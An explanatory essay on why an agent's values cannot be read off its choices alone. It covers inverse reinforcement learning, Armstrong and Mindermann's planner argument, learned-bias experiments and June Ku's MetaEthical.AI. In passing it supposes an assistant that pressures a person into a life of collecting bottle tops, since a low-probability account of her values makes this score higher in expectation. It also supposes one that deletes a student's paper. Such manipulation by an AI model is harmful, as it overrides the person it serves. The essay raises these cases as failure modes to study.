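Suppose Mara walks from her desk to the kitchen and then gets a coffee, after which the day ends. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. On one account, only the coffee has a reward, 10, so the route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at her desk. A second account adds a potential of 5 for the kitchen and 0 for everything else. She then gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for entering the kitchen and 10 − 5 = 5 for the coffee, because leaving the kitchen subtracts its potential. The total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is also 9. Her walk is consistent with her going to the kitchen only for the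 coffee and with her getting a reward on arrival.

How much more an observer can learn depends on how he thinks Mara chooses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows what he could learn from unlimited data. If she always takes a best action, her behaviour reveals which actions are best and very little else. An observer who sees her take coffee every time never learns whether she prefers tea to water.

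A somewhat erratic agent reveals more. Under the Boltzmann model, an agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(βA), where A measures how good the action is and β measures how strongly she favours better actions. If Mara takes coffee three times as often as tea, the difference in value between them is ln 3/β, or about 1.1/β. Such a policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and what Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. A maximum causal entropy agent, who gives up some reward to keep her behaviour varied, reveals exactly as much.

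Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms and extends these limits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) carries the result about shaping over from finite tables to very general spaces of states and actions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given maximum-entropy policy π. With β set to 1, it is

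r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s')]

where ν can be any function of the state (and of time, if the policy changes over time), and E is the average over possible next states. If ν is zero everywhere, the reward for each action is just the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This reward reproduces her behaviour perfectly. But it gives Mara a reason to walk to the kitchen that has nothing to do with the coffee.

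An observer needs a further rule or assumption to choose among these rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalisation, a rule that picks one representative from each set of equivalent rewards. This is convenient for estimation, but a convention isn't evidence of which reward is the agent's own. A substantive assumption can help identify it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers rewards that depend only on the agent's state. The agent's policy determines such a reward up to a constant if transitions vary enough that any non-constant potential would make the reward depend on the action too. Without a restriction on the rewards, more data from the same environment doesn't help the observer choose among them.

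### When the remaining freedom matters

Defenders can reply that the reward function doesn't need to be unique. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for the intended use. A robot meant to copy an expert in the same surroundings, for example, needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the expert's. Ge, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists four-legged walking and simulated highway driving among the method's practical successes of this kind.

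A theorem also supports the reply. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to the first two of these. So if Mara really chooses this way, all the rewards that fit her behaviour rank policies in the same order, including policies she would never follow. This is close to what the representation theorems were supposed to provide. Skalse and colleagues make the connection explicit for an agent who ranks lotteries over whole courses of events. Her total reward is then determined except for the choice of unit and zero point, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

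Researchers studying games have adopted a similar standard. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to find a reward that approximately preserves a player's best responses to the other players, because recovering the exact reward is often impossible.

All of this assumes that the surroundings stay the same. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell thought a reward function was the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task, but the guarantees fail when it is transferred to new surroundings.

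The two accounts of Mara's reward can recommend different choices if the discount factor γ changes. Suppose a biscuit on her desk is worth 6 to her and would end her day at once. With γ at 0.9, the coffee route is worth 9 on both accounts, so it beats the biscuit. Now suppose an assistant uses the inferred reward with γ at 0.5. If only the coffee has a reward, the route is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the assistant would choose the biscuit. On the account with the kitchen potential, the route is worth 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, so the assistant would send her for coffee.

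A change in the odds can be just as bad. Suppose a drinks machine gives Mara coffee 80 per cent of the time and tea otherwise. Rewards of 10 for coffee and 5 for tea average 9, but so do rewards of 8 for coffee and 13 for tea. Under either pair, she should choose the machine over a glass of juice worth 8. If someone refills the machine so that it gives tea 80 per cent of the time, its average is 6 under the first pair and 12 under the second, so she should choose the juice under the first pair and the machine under the second.

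Skalse and Abate prove that after any change to the transition probabilities or the discount factor, however small, some pair of rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well will be as far apart as possible in the new setting. The distance between two rewards measures how badly one could do by following the wrong one. For the discount factor, the result requires only that the agent's actions affect what happens. The result is about the worst rewards that fit, so a method that favours simple rewards might do much better in practice, but the improvement would come from the preference for simplicity rather than from the observed behaviour.

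Observers can reduce the ambiguity by watching an agent in several environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to settle differences in reward that matter in another, so it recommends varied environments. A second machine with different odds would show whether Mara prefers coffee or tea, provided that, as Savage assumes about prizes, a cup of tea is worth the same to her whichever machine it comes from.

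Working out someone's volition also changes the odds, because it replaces her credences with accurate ones. Suppose Mara can choose between a bet that wins her a dinner if it rains and a lottery that gives her a 0.4 chance of a dinner whatever the weather. Under both accounts of her credence in rain, the rain bet scores 0.3 and the lottery 0.4, so both correctly predict that she will take the lottery. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.5. If a dinner is worth 1 to her in any weather, the rain bet scores 0.5 and the lottery 0.4, so her volition is the rain bet. If a dinner is worth 0.5 in rain and 1.75 in dry weather, the rain bet scores 0.25 and the lottery 0.45, so her volition is the lottery.

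## The case that choices alone leave values undetermined

An observer can infer Mara's wants from her trips to the kitchen only if he knows how she turns those wants into choices. He might assume that she always takes a best action, or that she takes better actions more often according to a known rule. But people also make systematic mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. To avoid wrongly concluding that she wanted to lose sleep over a late paper, an observer has to work out how she reasons as well as what she wants.

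Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't work out both what an agent wants and how it reasons from its choices alone. Wei Dai made a similar claim about pairs of probabilities and utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for any kind of faulty reasoning, and they also argue that choosing the simplest account that fits the agent's choices doesn't solve the problem.

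### Planners and rewards

A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It covers everything between a person's wants and her acts, including her skill at planning, her biases and her false beliefs. If p is Mara's planner, R is her reward function and π is her policy, then p(R) = π. Any other pair of planner and reward function that produces π is also compatible with her behaviour.

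Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the best possible behavioural evidence. He knows Mara's whole policy, π, and how her surroundings work, so he can already predict everything she will do. Yet every possible reward function is compatible with π, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

If Mara chooses well, watching her use a second drinks machine could show whether she prefers coffee or tea. But this wouldn't help here, because her policy already includes what she would do at every machine.

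Someone who acts on Mara's behalf also can't eliminate the risk of choosing badly for her. Suppose A and B could each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Mara, and an assistant has to choose one for her without knowing which she prefers. At worst, the assistant picks an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1, so she loses 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst loss possible.

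### Three accounts of the same choice

Most of the compatible pairs are bizarre, but three are easy to construct from the policy itself. Suppose Mara picks A over B.

| How she chooses | Reward for A | Reward for B | Her choice | Best option for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | A | A |
| Takes A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | A | Either |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | A | B |

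In the top row, Mara is a perfect maximiser who gets a reward for following her policy. In the middle row, she wants nothing but acts the same way. In the bottom row, she is a perfect minimiser who picks whatever is worst for her. An assistant who relied on the bottom row would take A away from her and give her B.

The maximiser account looks sensible when it has only one choice to explain, but much less sensible if Mara takes A when the waiter mentions A first and B when he mentions B first. Most people would say that she doesn't care much either way and that the order sways her. On the maximiser account, she gets a reward for taking whichever option he mentions first, so the order doesn't bias her at all. The same account describes someone who smokes every day and regrets it as wanting each cigarette and also wanting to express regret afterwards.

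### Why simplicity does not rule them out

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory. One might expect a sensible account of Mara to be shorter than one that includes a reward for each thing she does.

But any program that describes a compatible planner and reward function needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output her policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.

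Building the three odd accounts from the policy also takes little code. The maximiser account needs the policy, a line that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, and a line that picks the action with the highest reward. The account on which she wants nothing needs the policy and a reward of zero everywhere. The minimiser account is the maximiser account with two minus signs. If the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits, and the conversions from pair to policy and from policy to odd account each add at most a hundred, none of the odd accounts takes more than 1,000,200 bits.

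Minus signs can also be added to the sensible account of Mara, or to whichever account is right. If one reverses all her rewards and has her planner treat every reward as its opposite, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is almost the same length. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so if the reversal added ten bits, the reversed account would be about a thousand times less likely than the original. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language. In a language built around minimising losses, the reversed account could be the shorter one.

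Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible account is much longer than the three odd ones. This is a conjecture, which they support mostly with evidence that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to include the size of each such bias. It also has to settle what counts as a bias, even though Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to some well-known decision problems are rational.

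A critic replied online that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Someone could explain the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a single "law" that lists every event, and that explanation would be barely longer than the shortest program for that history. Most physicists don't see this as a reason to give up Occam's razor. The critic also pointed out that Mara's behaviour is itself complicated, so the sensible account might be the shortest way to generate it, even if it is long.

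This disagreement depends on how much someone with the shortest program for Mara's behaviour would have to add to get the sensible account. If her brain contains something like a reward function and a planner, the program might already include them, and he would have to add very little. If the line between her wants and her mistakes depends on who is judging, he would also have to add a description of the judge. The variation between cultures is some evidence that the line depends on the judge, but people can also disagree about a line that exists independently of them. The point about minus signs holds in either case.

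Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising accounts that take a long time to run does not exclude the account on which Mara ignores rewards, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the length of the reward function does not exclude it either, because a reward of zero everywhere is as short as a reward function can be. Limiting only the length of the planner does not exclude the maximiser or the minimiser. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally long excludes all three, but not a mixture that treats her as ignoring rewards in some situations and maximising them in the rest.

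Spreading credence over many accounts of what a person wants can be dangerous too. Suppose an assistant that maximises expected reward could pressure Mara into spending her life collecting bottle tops. It is 99 per cent sure that this would go against her wants, but on the remaining account, whatever she does under pressure is what she wants. Left alone, she would get 10 units of reward on either account. If pressured, she would get 8 on the first account and 500 on the second. The expected reward from pressuring her is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 500 = 12.92, which is more than 10, so the assistant would do it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

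### Is there a fact about what she wants?

Two conclusions are easy to confuse here. The first is that an observer can't infer what Mara wants without assumptions about how she reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they are partly about what counts as reasoning well, and observation alone can't supply them. The second, much stronger conclusion is that there is no fact about what she wants.

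The argument about planners supports only the weaker conclusion, that Mara's behaviour alone cannot reveal what she wants. A patient's symptoms may fit two diseases equally well even though she has only one of them. To show that there is no fact about what Mara wants, we would have to show that nothing besides her behaviour could determine it. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves allow that the algorithm inside an agent might.

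A commenter in an online discussion of human preferences tried to close this gap with an argument about physics. A complete physical description of a person lists particles and forces, but no preferences or utility function. So saying that a physical system wants something is an interpretation, much like saying that marks on paper mean something. Decision theory can't help, because it takes goals as given.

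Another participant answered that we know, in principle, how to go from a utility function to a physical object, by writing a program that pursues it and building a machine to run it. So we could go backwards, by listing every possible implementation of every utility function and checking which one matches the person. But people would match only flawed implementations, and the same person could be a flawed implementation of two different utility functions. Choosing between them would require a theory of which implementation is less flawed, which is the missing assumption about how the person reasons. The reply does show that the absence of the word "preference" from physics proves little, since a list of particles wouldn't include the word "thermostat" either.

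Interpretivism is the philosophical view that what an agent wants depends on interpretation. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a well-known starting point for it. As *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* quotes him, one first decides to treat an object as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and finally predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Someone following this procedure would never consider the account on which Mara is a minimiser, because the procedure starts by treating her as rational.

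The essay goes further, claiming that "Mara has these preferences" is not a fact about the world. People interpret one another with much the same instinctive empathy, so their interpretations agree and the preferences seem to be facts. People once applied the same empathy to the weather. "Thor is angry" is a simple explanation of thunder for anyone with a human brain, although a program for Thor's mind would be far longer than the equations of electromagnetism. An artificial intelligence without this empathy could predict human behaviour perfectly and conclude that humans are fully rational, and on this view it would not be wrong.

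In the comments, a reader called Veedrac objected with an analogy to temperature. A temperature scale can go up or down as things get hotter, and simplicity doesn't favour either. Making "the number" bigger is therefore not enough to make a room warmer, but one room can still be warmer than another. Veedrac thought that people's preferences are similar. It is a fact that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, however many functions could represent that preference.

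The essay's author replied that an outside observer with no human empathy wouldn't attribute any particular preferences to people, and that preferences in a subjective sense are enough. The analogy is good up to a point, but we can tell which of two rooms is warmer because heat flows from one to the other, whichever scale we use. Veedrac needs something that plays the same role for wants, and he proposes the state of liking something, which a person has in addition to her dispositions to act. If such states exist and an observer can identify them, interpretivism is false, and the argument about planners doesn't rule this out.

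Even if interpretivism is true, it may leave little open. One participant in the discussion about physics noted that predictions also rest on an assumption that observation can't justify, that the future will resemble the past, yet nobody thinks this makes all predictions equally good. Perhaps any reasonable starting assumptions about Mara would lead to nearly the same account of what she wants. This is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tried some of these assumptions.

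### Assuming a limited set of mistakes

Instead of assuming that Mara reasons well, an observer can list the ways in which she might reason badly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) consider two, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. An agent who discounts hyperbolically divides the utility of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. As she gets closer to two rewards, she may switch from the larger, later one to the smaller, sooner one.

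Their example is a walker called Alice, who sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe and ends up in a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose the cafe is worth 8 to her, the doughnut shop is worth 6, and k is 1. At the start, the shop is 9 steps away and the cafe is 11, so the shop scores 6/10 = 0.6 and the cafe scores 8/12, or about 0.67. Eight steps later, the shop scores 6/2 = 3 and the cafe scores 8/4 = 2, so she goes in for a doughnut. Alice is "naive" because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated". She foresees that she would change her mind on that route, so she takes a longer one that avoids the shop.

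Evans and colleagues describe each possible agent by her utilities, her beliefs, her type (naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all), her discount rate k, and how randomly she acts. They multiply the prior probability of each agent by the probability that she would have walked the observed route, then rescale the results to sum to 1. If the observer knows that Alice's beliefs are accurate, her route implies either that she acts very randomly or that she is naive and likes the cafe more than the doughnut shop, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

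They then checked these inferences against people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice rated four explanations of her next walk. They rated temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without being told what the walker liked or knew. Here, explanations about false beliefs or simple preferences did better than temptation. Some suggested that the walker didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop, or was heading for a noodle shop without realising it was closed. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each route.

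In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, with a detour like Beth's on the trip to the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of participants thought she did. A model that left out impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts, since she chose them more often. The result suggests that people don't just count choices, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so the 54 per cent is compatible with an even split.

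The walkers were drawings on a grid, so there was no independent fact about what they wanted. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard, assuming that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that people share normative assumptions, the experiments show that a short list of errors can reproduce some of those assumptions, but they can't show that the assumptions are true.

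The list also has to contain the right errors. Someone who explained the student's lateness by impatience alone might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that deletes her half-finished paper so that she can enjoy writing it again. To avoid choosing a list, they tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated an agent who plans perfectly and five who are impatient, short-sighted or wrong about the odds, along with a noisy version of each. These twelve agents moved around small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. The researchers used a neural network as the planner. They scored the inferred reward by planning perfectly for it and measuring how much true reward that plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

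| What the method assumes | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent always plans perfectly | 67.0 |
| The agent is noisy but has no other bias | 79.7 |
| The agent is close to a perfect planner, and the method learns the rest | 86.4 |
| The method knows the rewards in some tasks and learns the planner from those | 89.5 |
| Neither of these; the method learns planner and reward together from nothing | 2.6 |

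Learning the agent's errors did better on average than assuming the wrong ones. Shah and colleagues were cautious because the neural network was an imperfect planner. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation, the score on the agent that planned perfectly rose to 98.1, against 86.9 for the method that knew some rewards. But the exact calculation scored only 8.7 on the noisy version of the same agent, so it helps only when its assumption about the agent is roughly right.

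The bottom row is the best experimental illustration of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With no starting assumption about competence, the method recovered almost nothing of what the agents wanted, yet it was better at predicting their actions. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's actions, while the version that assumed competence at the start predicted 63.6 per cent. An observer who judged the two methods by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one that was worse at recovering what the agents wanted.

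Both successful methods assume that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different areas of life. One method also assumes that the agent is nearly competent. The other needs some tasks where the observer already knows what the agent wants, and that knowledge has to come from some other source.

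An agent's mistakes can even help an observer infer her preferences, if he knows what kind of mistakes she makes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her route reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes more, which shows the observer which one that is. But this works only if he already knows she is an optimist. If he thought she was rational, he would misjudge how much she minds falling into the hole.

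A newer approach assumes that the agent's mistakes will fade. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the reward of someone who is still learning to act well. In one version, her average shortfall from the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero over time. In the other, her behaviour approaches a Boltzmann policy. They prove that some inference methods have guarantees in these settings, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The theorems concern idealised learners and assume the direction of learning. If the waiter's order gradually stops swaying Mara and she settles on A, she may be getting better at choosing what she likes, but the same choices also fit a minimiser who is getting better at choosing what she dislikes.

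### Asking her about her mistakes

Mara can tell observers about some of her errors, so they don't have to guess at them all. She might say that she meant to order A and that the waiter confused her. The smoker might say that she wishes she could stop. These statements seem to separate wants from mistakes directly.

But a policy includes what someone would say, so every account compatible with the policy already fits their statements. On the maximiser account, Mara says "that was a mistake" because she gets a reward for saying it, while on the account that she ignores rewards, she says it whatever the rewards are. An observer who uses her statements as evidence of what she wants has to assume that she usually recognises her mistakes and usually tells the truth about them.

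People's self-assessments are not very stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research which found that the order of questions changed what people said about their own values, and that people failed to notice their own biases. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which answer to a decision problem was rational after the researchers argued for one of the answers. So an observer who relies on what Mara says also has to decide which of her statements to rely on, for example her first answer or the one she gives after hearing the arguments.

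Still, this is a much weaker assumption than that she always chooses well, and it can rule out the minimiser account, which simplicity can't. If Mara were a minimiser, nearly everything she did would be a mistake, and she would be wrong almost every time she said she was happy with a choice. An observer need only assume that she is right about this more often than not. He would still need finer assumptions to work out how much the waiter's order sways her, or whether she likes A enough to pay extra for it.

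## Reading the decision procedure from the agent's internal structure

An observer could look at what happens in Mara's brain after she hears the waiter and before she orders, instead of relying on what she says about her mistakes. Yudkowsky suggested this in 2003, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument does not rule it out. In MetaEthical.AI, which she published as computer code with a commentary, June Ku tries to specify exactly what the observer should look for.

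Ku wanted to define a goal for an advanced AI in terms of people's values. She assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. She takes the notion of a causal model from Judea Pearl. Such a model covers both what ordinarily happens and what would happen if someone intervened to change one variable. So the observer knows Mara's policy and also how her brain would proceed from any state, including states it will never enter.

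Nobody has such a model or computer, but assuming both helps us ask whether Mara's wants can be determined in principle. If we still couldn't determine what she wants with both, we couldn't do it with better brain scanners either.

### Matching an algorithm to a brain

A decision algorithm, in Ku's sense, describes a brain in terms of credences and preferences instead of bare causal states. Her procedure searches the possible algorithms for the one that fits best. Her outline of the method, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), requires an "implementation function", which translates brain states into states of the algorithm. The algorithm must be isomorphic to the brain's causal processes, meaning that translating a brain state and then running the algorithm always gives the same decision as letting the brain run and then translating the result.

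Suppose two machines each fetch one of two boxes, one holding coffee and the other tea. Each machine receives two signals: where a sensor last detected coffee, and whether someone has warned that the boxes have been swapped since.

The first machine is a lookup table that stores four entries, one for each combination of signals, and does what the entry for the current signals specifies. The second machine is a utility maximiser. It stores a credence that the coffee is on the left, a utility of 10 for coffee and a utility of 4 for tea, each in a separate part. It calculates the expected utility of each box and takes the box with the higher expected utility.

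| Coffee last detected | Warning | Maximiser's credence in "coffee on the left" | Score for left | Score for right | Box both machines take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | No | 0.9 | 9.4 | 4.6 | Left |
| Left | Yes | 0.1 | 4.6 | 9.4 | Right |
| Right | No | 0.1 | 4.6 | 9.4 | Right |
| Right | Yes | 0.9 | 9.4 | 4.6 | Left |

The two machines behave identically in every test, but an engineer can tell them apart by opening them. If he swaps the two stored utilities in the second machine, the algorithm predicts that all four choices will reverse, and they do. If he sets the stored credence to 0.4 by hand, the algorithm gives 6.4 for left and 7.6 for right, and the machine goes right. The translation holds for these settings too, so the second machine passes the isomorphism test for this algorithm.

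The lookup table has no part that holds a credence or a utility. To reverse all four choices, the engineer has to rewrite four entries one at a time. After he has rewritten two, the table matches no pair of utilities, because with the credences above, changing the utilities either reverses all four choices, reverses none, or makes the machine indifferent in every case. So the table fails the test if each part of the algorithm must match a separate part of the machine.

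But a different algorithm does fit the table, one that assigns a utility of 1 to following the stored entry and 0 to anything else, so failing this test doesn't show that the table has no volition. The degenerate accounts of Mara use the same trick, since in them she gets a reward for whatever she does.

### Compression and charity

Many algorithms would fit a brain, so Ku adds further criteria. The algorithm should compress the brain's workings by replacing a very long list of neuron-level rules with a much shorter description. It should be "ambitious", explaining as much of the brain as possible, which counts against an algorithm that perfectly describes only a small part. It should also be charitable. In the outline, this means having credences that obey the probability calculus and choosing effective means to its ends.

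*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* requires the algorithm to compress the brain's behaviour, while the later outline requires it to compress the brain's causal transition function, the rule that takes each brain state to the next. The two machines behave identically, so the same shortest description fits the behaviour of both, and it need not include coffee. A description of their inner workings has to include four entries for one machine and a credence and two utilities for the other. The later version is therefore better for recovering wants, because the earlier one could discard the information about internal structure that distinguishes the two machines.

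### What the symbols stand for

Ku has to say what an algorithm's symbols refer to, because a credence of 0.9 in a symbol isn't yet a belief about coffee, for example. She starts with sense data, which refer only to their own occurrence, and builds everything else from logical and causal combinations of them. A brain can refer to things outside itself if it reasons about, say, "the cause of this sensation and that one". Ku holds that an observer should attribute this richer content only when it explains the brain's dynamics and behaviour better than "this sensation" alone does.

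A commenter objected that what an agent wants also depends on its surroundings. Two identical thermostats, one controlling a heater and the other an air conditioner, push a room's temperature in opposite directions, so an observer has to look at the wiring to know what each is for. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, whatever they are connected to. On her view, the two thermostats have the same goal. This seems odd for thermostats, but it keeps the content of a want inside the agent, where it can explain the agent's behaviour.

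The procedure takes the agent's surroundings into account at a later step. Before comparing people's wants, it replaces each mental description with whatever the description refers to in the actual world. For example, it replaces Fred's description "the box containing the diamond" with box B. This step achieves part of what Yudkowsky achieved by replacing credences with true frequencies.

### From present wants to rational values

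Ku doesn't want the AI to act on people's present wants, which may be products of bias or bad reasoning. People have standards for deciding what to value and how to make decisions. Ku calls these standards higher-order utility functions. A person's rational values are roughly the ones she would reach if she met those standards better.

Ku first tried to extract the standards from the brain and apply them directly. She came to think that the brain is too messy for this, so the final version simulates every way the agent could continue from its present state. It then combines the values of these continuations, giving more weight to those that are more likely, that decide better by the agent's own standards, and that have more of what Ku calls agential identity. A continuation loses agential identity when its values have changed for reasons unrelated to its standards, such as noise or mere association.

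The example of the woman who has never taken heroin shows what the weights do. Suppose she has two continuations, each with a probability of 0.5. In one, she thinks about what she values and still doesn't want heroin. In the other, she takes it and craves more. Suppose the first scores 0.8 for deciding well and 0.9 for agential identity, the second scores 0.4 and 0.1, and the procedure multiplies these weights by the probability. The first then counts for 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the second for 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. The craving barely affects the result because it comes from the drug rather than her own standards. Fred's growing out of his hatred for Steve would keep its weight, since his own standards favour it. The procedure handles both cases better than Yudkowsky's 2003 formula did.

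One reader of the outline asked how to tell a distortion from a value, given that one person's bias may be another's taste, and added that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku answered that distortions are changes in value that don't come from satisfying higher-order standards, and that she doesn't believe in norms shared by all agents. Two people with different standards can therefore end up with different rational values. This answer is consistent, but it requires the procedure to find Mara's standards in her brain by the same matching that finds her liking for coffee, and the standards may be less stable and harder to identify than the liking.

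Ku has also compared her approach with Paul Christiano's "indirect normativity", which simulates a whole person thinking for a long time and uses their conclusion. She argues that such a simulation keeps the person's biases as well as their reasoning, and might drift or go subtly mad in its strange circumstances. Her own final version also simulates whole people, so the same objection applies unless the weights can pick out the continuations that reason well.

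### The code and its critics

One early commenter suspected that the code would contain functions nobody knows how to compute, citing a line about mapping each brain "to its rational self's values". Ku answered that the only uncomputable part she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of description length, and that a finite approximation could replace it. She said the rest should be computable in principle, though she described its computational complexity as "super-duper exponentially exponential". The procedure finds a brain's algorithm and rational values by examining the brain's responses to all possible inputs.

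About 42 per cent of the procedures in the code had an automated test when Ku wrote this, and these were generally the easier ones, since code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. She expected the remaining bugs to be minor. Even if she is right, such tests can show only that the code does what she intended, not that a brain wants whatever the code would return. Another commenter compared the project to AIXI, a theoretical agent that ignores limits on computation. He thought both were unworkable in practice but might serve as models of an ideal. Ku had summed up her project as "AIXI for Friendliness".

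The clearest technical mistake readers found was in how Ku's procedure handled risk. The procedure combined different people's values into a ranking of outcomes, without numbers. A commenter asked how it would choose between the middle of three outcomes and an even chance of the best or the worst. Suppose two people both rank a good dinner above a cinema ticket, and the ticket above nothing. If dinner has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, a coin toss between them is worth 0.5. Someone who values the ticket at 0.6 should take it, while someone who values it at 0.2 should take the coin toss, even though their rankings are the same. Ku accepted the point and said she would probably have to rank lotteries instead of outcomes, which would add the information von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive utilities.

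The same commenter noticed that the compromise depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose one person ranks coffee above both tea in a blue cup and tea in a red cup, and another ranks it below both. They disagree about two pairs of outcomes. If everyone regards the cups as equivalent and the procedure merges the two tea outcomes, they disagree about only one pair, so their rankings count as closer together. Ku replied that her initial version takes the list of outcomes as given, perhaps by the AI's own model of the world. For a single person's wants, this gap is smaller than the one about lotteries, because there is no compromise to affect.

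### Rocks, walls and lookup tables

Ku's method requires that there be a fact about which algorithm a brain implements. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle argued similarly in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running the WordStar word processor.

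Putnam's construction compares a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07, with an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Gravity and radiation from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam labels every state of the rock in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and every state in the other minutes B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton would. With other labels, it could go through the steps of someone deciding to have coffee.

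Putnam's claim about rocks is no threat to an observer who already knows Mara's policy, because a rock doesn't behave as she does. His more limited claim about automata with inputs and outputs is more worrying. He argued that any system that responds to inputs in the right way implements the automaton, whatever is inside it. If he was right, the isomorphism test adds nothing to what the observer knows from behaviour, and it gives no grounds for attributing a desire for coffee to the maximiser but not to the lookup table.

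In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replied that the mapping must also hold for states that the system did not enter, because an automaton's rules cover all of its states. If the rules also take state C to state D, something in the rock has to count as C and reliably lead to whatever counts as D. Putnam's labels cover only the states that the rock passed through. Even the transitions between those states may not be reliable, since a slight change in the surroundings at 12:03 might have sent the rock into a state with no label.

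Chalmers then showed how to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose a system contains a clock, which runs through its states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence of states reliable, and the dial's other settings stand for the automaton's states that never came up. Such a system implements every automaton that takes no input. For automata with inputs, the system needs a dial and a record of every input so far. It then implements every automaton that responds to inputs in the same way as the system. For example, one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero in either case. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, then by this standard it also checks for primes.

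The same leniency helps the lookup table. If its internal state counts as a single unit, one can label the state "has found the first or fourth entry" as "credence 0.9, coffee worth 10, tea worth 4", and give the states for the other two entries the same label but with credence 0.1. The labels then give the right box for every signal. A dial could supply the states with other utilities.

To fix this, Chalmers requires the states to have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each part of the state must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of the parts. Changing only the region for the utility of coffee must then have the effect the algorithm specifies. The maximiser meets this condition, but the table doesn't.

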